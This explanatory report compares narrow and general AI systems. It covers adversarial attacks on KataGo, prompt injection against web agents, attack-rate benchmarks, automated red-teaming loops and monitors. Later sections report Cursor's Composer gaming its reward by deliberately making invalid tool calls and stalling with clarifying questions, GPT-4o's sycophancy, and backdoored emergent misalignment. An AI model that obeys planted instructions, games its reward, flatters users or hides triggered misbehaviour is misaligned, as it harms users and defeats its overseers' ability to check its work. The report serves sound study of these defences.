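The third defence addressed a possible fault in the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training the second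 attacker took far more computing than training the new program, mainly because the program's training was short. The result shows that convolution is not the sole cause of the weakness, but it is weaker evidence of how much computing an attack on a fully trained transformer would need.

None of the three defended programs met the researchers' most intuitive standard, human robustness. A program fails this standard if, at some moments, an ordinary skilled person taking over without hindsight would consistently do much better. Against these attacks, an amateur can find the right reply almost every time.

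### Attempts since 2024

No published defence appears to have removed the ring weakness. Tseng and colleagues report that a network combining convolution and transformer layers, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since. KataGo's release notes up to May 2026 (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026) list experimental support for training transformers but no remedy for ring attacks. Release notes mostly cover software, though, so newer networks may be more resistant.

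Researchers have found similar weaknesses in other narrow systems. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Retraining reduced the attack's success from 91.2% to 16.2% but also lowered ordinary accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%. The attacker then found a different weak spot, which accounted for most of the remaining successes. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that programs trained by self-play on small poker games and other tasks did badly when an attacker removed some of their available actions, and that longer training did not restore their performance. No Go player can remove actions in this way, so the result is less closely related to KataGo's problem.

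Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but finding those attacks takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing. It searches for varied situations in which a program fails, instead of training an attacker. MADRID could supply more examples, but KataGo would still have to learn something from them that also worked on new rings.

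### Is self-play the wrong kind of feedback?

A defender of specialised learning systems can reply that KataGo had plenty of practice but the wrong kind. Rings are rare in normal play, and an opponent that also misjudges them will seldom use one to set a trap. Suppose rings decide a fraction $q$ of practice games and KataGo misjudges them with probability $m$. KataGo then loses about $qm$ of its practice games because of them. With invented values of $q=1/10{,}000$ and $m=97\%$, that is roughly one game in 10,000, so training would do little to correct the error. An adversary that creates a ring in every game raises $q$ to 1, and KataGo would lose 97% of those games.

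This explains how the weakness could persist through 57 million games, but not why it survived retraining. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo practised extensively against ring attacks and still lost to variations that people find no harder to handle. It seems to have learned to handle particular rings but not what they have in common, so the fault may lie in how deep networks generalise as well as in self-play. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* does not rule out either the training method or the nature of the game as a cause.

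One way to test the reply would be to train a Go program against a varied population of opponents. DeepMind used this approach for the video game StarCraft, and other alternatives to ordinary self-play have produced strong programs for poker and Stratego. Tseng and colleagues consider such methods promising, but playing those games well on average does not show that the methods would remove KataGo's weakness.

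KataGo is the strongest counterexample in this comparison to the idea that a narrow scope makes a system dependable. It had one task, exact rules, a clear result after every game and as much practice as its developers could pay for. These conditions made its average play superhuman but did not make its worst-case play good. However, these studies did not test a general model, so they give no reason to expect one to resist attack better.

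These results give some support to learning after release. KataGo's parameters stayed fixed during the matches, so it could lose hundreds of games in the same way without learning from them. Retraining against a known attack took few resources compared with finding a new one, and Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while attackers are still probing it. Such a program would probably stop losing to the same attack, but it would first have to lose some games to each new one, which is acceptable in a board game but not where a single failure can injure someone.

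## Web agents that meet hostile pages

Web agents are general models that read pages, click and type for a user. An attacker can write anything on a page or in an email that the agent might read, whereas KataGo's opponents can only place stones or pass. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text that the agent treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from the company's own testing, in which a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions and sent the letter.

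The agent could easily write an out-of-office reply. Broad training helps with tasks that are unfamiliar only to narrow systems, but here the agent faced hostile input during a familiar task.

### One channel for data and commands

A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the parts different authority, but nothing outside the model enforces the difference. Conventional software can often enforce a separation between commands and data. For example, a program that looks up a customer in a database can send the customer's name separately from the command, so the database never runs the name as a command.

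An agent cannot treat a page as inert in this way, because it has to understand the page to do its job. Some instructions on pages are legitimate, such as a note on a form about which box to fill in first. The model has to judge whether to follow an instruction based on what the user wanted. OpenAI accepts that this makes firm guarantees difficult.

The damage depends on what the agent can access and do. If it can only read public pages and report back, planted text can at worst mislead the user, but if it can also read private mail and send messages, the text can make it leak private information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, calls this combination of private data and the power to act especially dangerous. The attacker does not have to choose a victim, since one planted text can affect every agent that reads it.

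Agents also weaken the same-origin policy, a browser protection dating from 1995 that stops one website from reading another's data. An agent that works across several sites can carry data between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers and found that in four, a hostile page could use the agent to read data from other sites. Attackers have begun to target agents outside the laboratory. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

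### What the tests allow the attacker

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people wrote prompt injections against frontier models, then kept about 1,800 that worked well on several models. The attacks are designed to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money while it writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacks are fixed, so an attacker can try several but cannot adjust them to the model being tested.

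Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, puts the chance of a successful attack at 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within 10 and 1.0% within 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figures are 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week, gives 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards on. It tested the Claude models without their special defences against injection but with general filters for dangerous requests, so the difference in safeguards probably doesn't explain Claude's lead. Both companies have released newer models since.

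These rates also depend on which attacks are in the collection. In July, when it contained 1,130 attacks, the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After Gray Swan added about 670 attacks, the rates rose to 4.8% and 27.0%. A change in how Anthropic's filters handled requests during the test may account for part of the rise for Opus 5.

Anthropic also uses attackers that improve with practice. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice. The table shows the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 in September and the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

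| Test | What the attacker was allowed | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, after practising on them against older Claude models | 9.26% (31 scenarios) | 2.05% (18) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 attempts on each of the same 40, after longer and more varied training | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
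| Using a computer screen | 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, after practising on them | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) |
| Browsing | 10 attempts in each of 110 environments, with attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |

Defences that pass fixed tests often fail when attackers adapt. The earlier coding attacker succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, which made it seem safer than Fable 5.1, but a stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic considers these tests harsher than real life because a real attacker does not know the exact task in advance and risks detection with every attempt. This is fair, but an attacker can also buy the same product and practise on it in private.

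No attack succeeded in the 110 browsing environments, which is encouraging but calls for the same caution as the hospital study's failure to find harmful answers. Even if the 110 were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable environments could be as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. The attacks also came from tests on an older model, and nobody had adapted them to the safeguards.

Most of Fable 5.1's failures in the coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when one of Anthropic's filters suspects that a request concerns cyberattacks. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter sent Opus 4.8 about 64% of requests. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse by users thus made the product easier for outsiders to attack. However, the filter may have sent Opus 4.8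 the requests with the most effective planted text, in which case the comparison makes Fable 5.1 look stronger than it is.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, as in a programming contest with a checker. If each of $k=100$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p=1\%$, the same formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives about a 63% chance of at least one success. Measured success rates rise more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports them for a 2025 model, VentureBeat reports them for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a screen, and Anthropic published those for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

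| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

Attempts are not independent because they share a scenario and a model. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average success rate is 1%. A hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed in the vulnerable scenario and always fail in the rest, so the overall success rate is 10%, well short of 63%. More generally, if the success probability $P$ varies between scenarios and attempts within each are independent,

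$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-P)^k\right]\le 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[P]\right)^k.$$

This is good news for most users in the example, but not for those in the vulnerable scenario, whose risk on a single attempt is ten times the published average. The inequality also assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts, so an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

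### OpenAI's attacker and the training loop

In December 2025 OpenAI described a defence that changes as attacks do. It built the defence for Atlas, its browser with an agent inside, and each round has four steps:

1. An automated attacker, itself a language model, proposes a text to plant.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on that text and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the text and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final version. Reinforcement learning makes it better at this by rewarding attacks that work.
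4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on attacks that defeat the current one, and improves the monitoring and written instructions around it.

The attacker has access to reasoning that OpenAI hides from the public, so the company hopes to find weaknesses before outsiders do. The attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI then gave all Atlas users a newly trained agent. The announcement does not compare attack rates before and after the training, and it describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

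Later system cards include attack success rates. OpenAI's newer automated attacker, GPT-Red, learned through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In August 2026, its planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts. OpenAI expanded this kind of training for GPT-6 Astra, and the rate on its internal tests fell to 0.21%.

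On Gray Swan's benchmark, whose attacks came from outside OpenAI, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by about two-thirds. The training therefore seems to help Astra resist more than GPT-Red's own methods, although Gray Swan's attacks did not adapt to Astra. An improvement against GPT-Red alone would be weak evidence of this, since KataGo learned to beat the attackers it practised against and still lost to new ones.

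Here the model is general and the developer runs the learning loop. The agent's parameters do not change while it works, so it can fall for the same page again before OpenAI releases an update. An agent that learned directly from everything it read would react sooner, but an attacker could then use a page to influence what it learns as well as to give it instructions. A developer can also test each new version before releasing it to users. Some information from use still enters the loop, because OpenAI looks for real attacks on its products and has the automated attacker imitate them.

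This kind of adaptation gives all users the same defence, including users nobody has attacked, whereas most advocates of continual learning describe an agent that becomes better at a particular user's work. The defence's value depends on whether OpenAI can find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them.

### Narrow safeguards around a general model

Developers also surround the general model with components that each do one job. In Anthropic's products, detectors called probes check incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In a setting called auto mode, a classifier also checks the model's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Microsoft has a method for isolating untrusted text from the rest of the input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

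If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% get through both, but the test results suggest that layers can fail together. Probes reduced the success rates of both coding attackers against Fable 5.1 by almost four-fifths. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, the stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts without probes and 15.76% with them. The probes apparently also missed most of the attacks that Sonnet 5 followed.

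Detectors also raise false alarms, which become a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one page in 100,000 is hostile and that a detector catches 90% of hostile pages but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each hostile page it catches. If every alarm interrupts the user, the user may soon dismiss them all without reading them.

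Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from a successful attack. Tech Digest reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that anyone will fully prevent prompt injection, and advises organisations to focus on reducing its impact. OpenAI tells Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, to check any action it asks them to confirm, and to give it specific tasks rather than asking it to go through their email and do whatever seems necessary.

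An agent confined to one job can have very few permissions. For example, an agent might read invoices and choose an account for each from a fixed list. A planted instruction could make it choose the wrong account, but not forward mail or send money, because the surrounding software gives it no way to do either. This limit holds however persuasive the planted text is, whereas training can only make a harmful action less likely.

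This is a good argument for narrow systems, but it concerns their permissions rather than their knowledge. The invoice agent could be a frontier model, and broad knowledge would help it with unusual bills. Training a model only on invoices would not make it safer if it had access to the company's email. However, limiting an agent's permissions also limits the jobs it can do, and people want web agents largely because they can do many.

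Asking the user to confirm important actions keeps more of the agent's usefulness. OpenAI tested its agents on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy on when to stop and ask. The policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. With the policy, Astra made fewer unauthorised transactions but leaked data about as often as without it. The policy works only if the model follows it, so it is a weaker protection than a permission that ordinary software enforces.

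Confining an agent to a simpler environment may also help, though the evidence for this can be misleading. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model worked through a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time with them. By September, however, a stronger version of Shade succeeded in most of its coding attempts against the newer Opus 5, so the earlier coding result may have depended partly on weak attackers.

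### One weakness in many products

Any improvement or weakness in a general model reaches all its uses at once. For example, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 when a filter suspected a cyberattack, so an attack that worked on Opus 4.8 could reach users of all three newer models.

The same attack can work on products from different companies. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that the security firm LayerX used one technique to get all six AI browser tools it tested to reveal sensitive data. Most of the companies had not yet fixed the problem. Brave, a browser maker itself, has warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable to planted instructions, according to Fortune (2025). Shared models may explain part of this, but any agent that receives pages and commands through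 one channel has the same basic problem, whoever trained it.

Shared weaknesses make the worst failure larger even when the average stays the same. If 1,000 agents read the same hostile email and each has a 1% chance of obeying its instructions, the outcome depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, about 10 will obey, and almost never more than 25. If they all run on one model and always react alike, there is a 99% chance that none obeys and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is 10 in both cases, but a bank or an insurer would prepare very differently for each.

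*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. Comparing how often two models are both right would mostly reflect their accuracy, so the study looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer:

$$P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{both wrong}).$$

If two models both answer a four-option question wrongly and pick their wrong answers at random, they will agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. As models improve, their remaining mistakes therefore seem to become more alike. The study did not test planted instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about web agents.

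Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark gives more direct evidence that attacks carry over between models, since it consists of attacks that did so. Gray Swan selected them for this reason, so the benchmark cannot show how common such attacks are. Anthropic's browsing test gives some idea of how common they are among one developer's models. Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 6.04% of attempts on Fable 5 and 2.64% on Fable 5.1, both without injection safeguards, so the later models kept some of the older model's weakness but not most of it.

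Correlated errors also limit how well one model can check another. Suppose an agent follows 5% of planted instructions and a second model, which monitors its actions, misses 5% of the harmful ones. If they fail independently, only 0.25% of attacks succeed. If the monitor misses half of the attacks that the agent falls for, 2.5% succeed, ten times as many. A monitor from another developer should help, but if both models are very accurate, their errors may still overlap more than expected. Ordinary software can enforce permissions without relying on either model's judgment.

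## Learning from users: Cursor's coding model and the GPT-4o update of 2025

OpenAI retrains its web agent on attacks that its own automated attacker generates. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has retrained its specialised programming models on what customers do with the models' output, and released the new versions to those customers within hours. It has published enough about its method for outsiders to follow it step by step, but the figures on how well the method works are the company's own.

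### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts the next edit a programmer will make. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that the model ran on every user action and handled more than 400 million requests a day.

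A wrong suggestion is distracting, and sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next, so the model also has to learn when not to make a suggestion. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, handled this with a separate filter. In 2022 the filter scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and withheld any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself by reinforcement learning.

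In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and withhold the rest. Rewards of $1-\tau$ and $-\tau$ would set the threshold at any chosen $\tau$.

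Cursor raises the average reward with a policy gradient method. Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $R$ be the reward. The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right].$$

Each update therefore makes accepted suggestions a little more likely in similar situations and rejected ones a little less likely. The formula requires actions from the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor needs users' reactions to the new version. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

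The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 75, for example, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same amount of work, and users would accept about 25 and reject about 54. Programmers would get about as many useful suggestions as before but many fewer useless ones, which would help them concentrate. However, Cursor compared the new model with its predecessor rather than with a version of the same model that hadn't learned from users, so other changes may have contributed.

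Acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Under the simplified reward, a closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time receives an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time receives 0.15, though the function may save far more work. Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size. GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, it first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

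### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and makes edits across a whole project. Developers usually train such agents in simulated projects, where a program can run tests and reward the agent if they pass. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a computer is easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not. In March 2026 they described a loop that learns from real users:

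1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
2. Software turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to change all the model's parameters, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own collection of software engineering tasks, to look for significant regressions.
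5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The model keeps learning after release, but Cursor pools all customers' reactions and gives everyone the same update, rather than training a separate model on each customer's habits. The company was also exploring versions for particular organisations or kinds of work.

Cursor reported the gains for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups of users. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. If these are relative changes, users who had sent 100 dissatisfied follow-ups would now send about 97. The faster responses may explain some of that drop.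 Gains of this size could add up over many updates, but the test doesn't show whether they did.

Composer's overall quality owes much more to earlier training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on the knowledge needed for coding, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 were built on a general model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. An outside review, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, judged that Composer 2.5 rivalled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at a fraction of the price. This is good evidence for specialised training, but it does not show how much learning from live users contributed.

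### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking, or reward gaming, means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Composer did this in live use at least twice.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads a file or runs a program. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid call, so those examples could never receive a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt would average −0.6, while an invalid call would in effect receive 0. Training would therefore discourage real attempts at hard tasks but not invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

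The second case was harder to recognise as a fault, because asking a clarifying question is often right when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user such questions, since it would not be penalised for code it had not written. Nothing in the reward made Composer stop once it had asked enough, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

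Jackson and colleagues think that live learning makes gaming more likely but also harder to hide. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users complain if their work isn't done, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. Composer 2.5 gives some support to the claim about simulations. In one kind of simulated task, Cursor removed a feature from a project and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the tests passed. The model once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's name and inputs. Another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor needed separate monitoring agents to find these shortcuts.

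The second half of the argument depends on users noticing the failure and on their reaction affecting the reward. Users presumably noticed the broken calls, but the data pipeline discarded the evidence. Users will also miss some failures. If nobody spots a security flaw in an edit, the edit stays in the code and counts as a success.

Feedback also becomes harder to use as tasks get longer. When Composer suggests a short edit, the user usually reacts within an hour, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets one judgement on thousands of actions. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. It still won't show which action was wrong. Cursor tried a partial remedy when training Composer 2.5. If the model called a tool that did not exist, the training system inserted a hint at that point listing the available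 tools, then trained the model to respond more as it had with the hint, even when the hint was absent. This corrects a mistake without waiting for the final reward, but something must first identify the mistake.

### What became of the specialist

Cursor justified Composer with the same argument about finite capacity that Goldfeder and colleagues make. It also argued that a model devoted to software engineering is cheaper to run, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

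Cursor has since moved towards a more general model. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor. Cursor contrasts Grok 4.5 with Composer 2.5, which it trained as a coding specialist, and describes the new model as its first built for more than software engineering, with uses in finance and legal work. Records of a specialist's work thus helped train a more general model. This change does not prove that specialisation had failed, because the partnership also gave Cursor far more computing power, which makes a general model easier to train.

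SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), for $60 billion according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The product, now called Grok Build, keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) reports that the product still offers other companies' models, including, for now, OpenAI's. The published results for Tab and Composer all predate the purchase, so they don't show how well the Grok models in the product learn from users.

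Learning from customers' work also creates a confidentiality risk that a fixed model trained on other data would not. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports one such concern, which arose while Cursor was developing a personal agent called Grok Bot. If a model learns from a file that the company should not have collected, removing what it learned is much harder than deleting the file.

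### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Cursor's users mostly wanted working code, which its reward sometimes failed to capture. With GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, users' approval was itself misleading. On 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing the user ahead of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

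OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and the training system scores them on several signals, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to think it would help, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But users may also give a thumbs-up to bad advice. Someone who asks whether to leave a job tomorrow may enjoy an enthusiastic yes and press the button long before finding out whether it was the right answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the update, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and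 had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A simple calculation shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on OpenAI's primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. These numbers are invented. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

$$R_{\text{honest}}=0.8-0.3w,\qquad R_{\text{flattering}}=0.6+0.2w.$$

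The honest answer earns more reward when $w$ is below 40%. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the definition of a good answer hasn't changed.

The calculation also shows why testing each change separately may not be enough. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the invented example, three changes that each shifted 15 points of weight towards approval would be harmless alone, but together they would shift 45 points and cross the threshold. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the thumbs signal contributed is uncertain. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases,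 though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. However, none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned users with harmful intentions, not a model that was too eager to agree with ordinary users.

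The A/B test also looked good, since the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. However, OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model trained to win approval will probably do well on these measures. The test was therefore not independent of the reward and could not show that the reward was misguided. Cursor's A/B test has a similar weakness, because it measured whether edits survived and whether users complained, and Cursor had trained the model on users' reactions. Cursor's separate coding benchmark is a better check in this respect.

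The only warning before release came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were not looking for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Late on Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the instructions was faster because it didn't involve changing the model's parameters.

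OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a harmful personality could now block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. These changes address the mistakes that OpenAI identified, but a test for sycophancy will not detect other problems, and OpenAI accepted that its tests would not catch everything.

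The fault spread to every user because they all shared one general model, but this also meant that a single rollback could remove it. OpenAI's model learned from users more slowly than Cursor's. OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind since the previous May, with time for expert testing before each one. The slower pace gave people a chance to notice the problem, but it did not ensure that the company acted on what they noticed.

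### When users want the system to fail

The people who rated GPT-4o did not intend to harm it, but some users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay were hostile. Microsoft designed Tay to pick up language from its conversations and released it on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, some users had coordinated to make it post racist and other abusive messages, partly by exploiting a feature that made it repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline. When a system learns from its conversations, hostile users can choose its training data as well as its input.

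Pooling feedback from many users gives some protection against false ratings. If 1% of users submit false ratings at random, they add noise that a large sample mostly averages out. But if those users concentrated on one rare topic, they could supply most of its ratings while hardly changing the overall averages. A company that trains a model on live feedback therefore needs to check where the data come from as well as what the new model does.

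### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

A mistake in feedback about code can affect how a model behaves on other tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues tested such a case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

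On a set of such questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, as well as dangerous advice. Across the models tested, the rate was as high as 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Because they selected the questions, the rates do not estimate how often a user would get such an answer in ordinary conversation, but the comparison with the original model shows that the fine-tuning caused the change.

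Two control experiments help explain the effect. It did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or after fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and it mattered that the assistant seemed to be deceiving someone who trusted it.

The problem can also be hard to find. The fine-tuned models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a tester who tried only such requests could have concluded that little was wrong. In another version of the experiment, the training examples had insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers almost only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed it.

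In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers later looked for a mechanism by comparing models' internal activity before and after such training. They found a pattern associated with morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. One interpretation is that the model already represents a malicious character, and making that character more active is an easier way to fit the examples than learning a separate habit for code. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour, which suggests that the change is easy to reverse once someone has found it.

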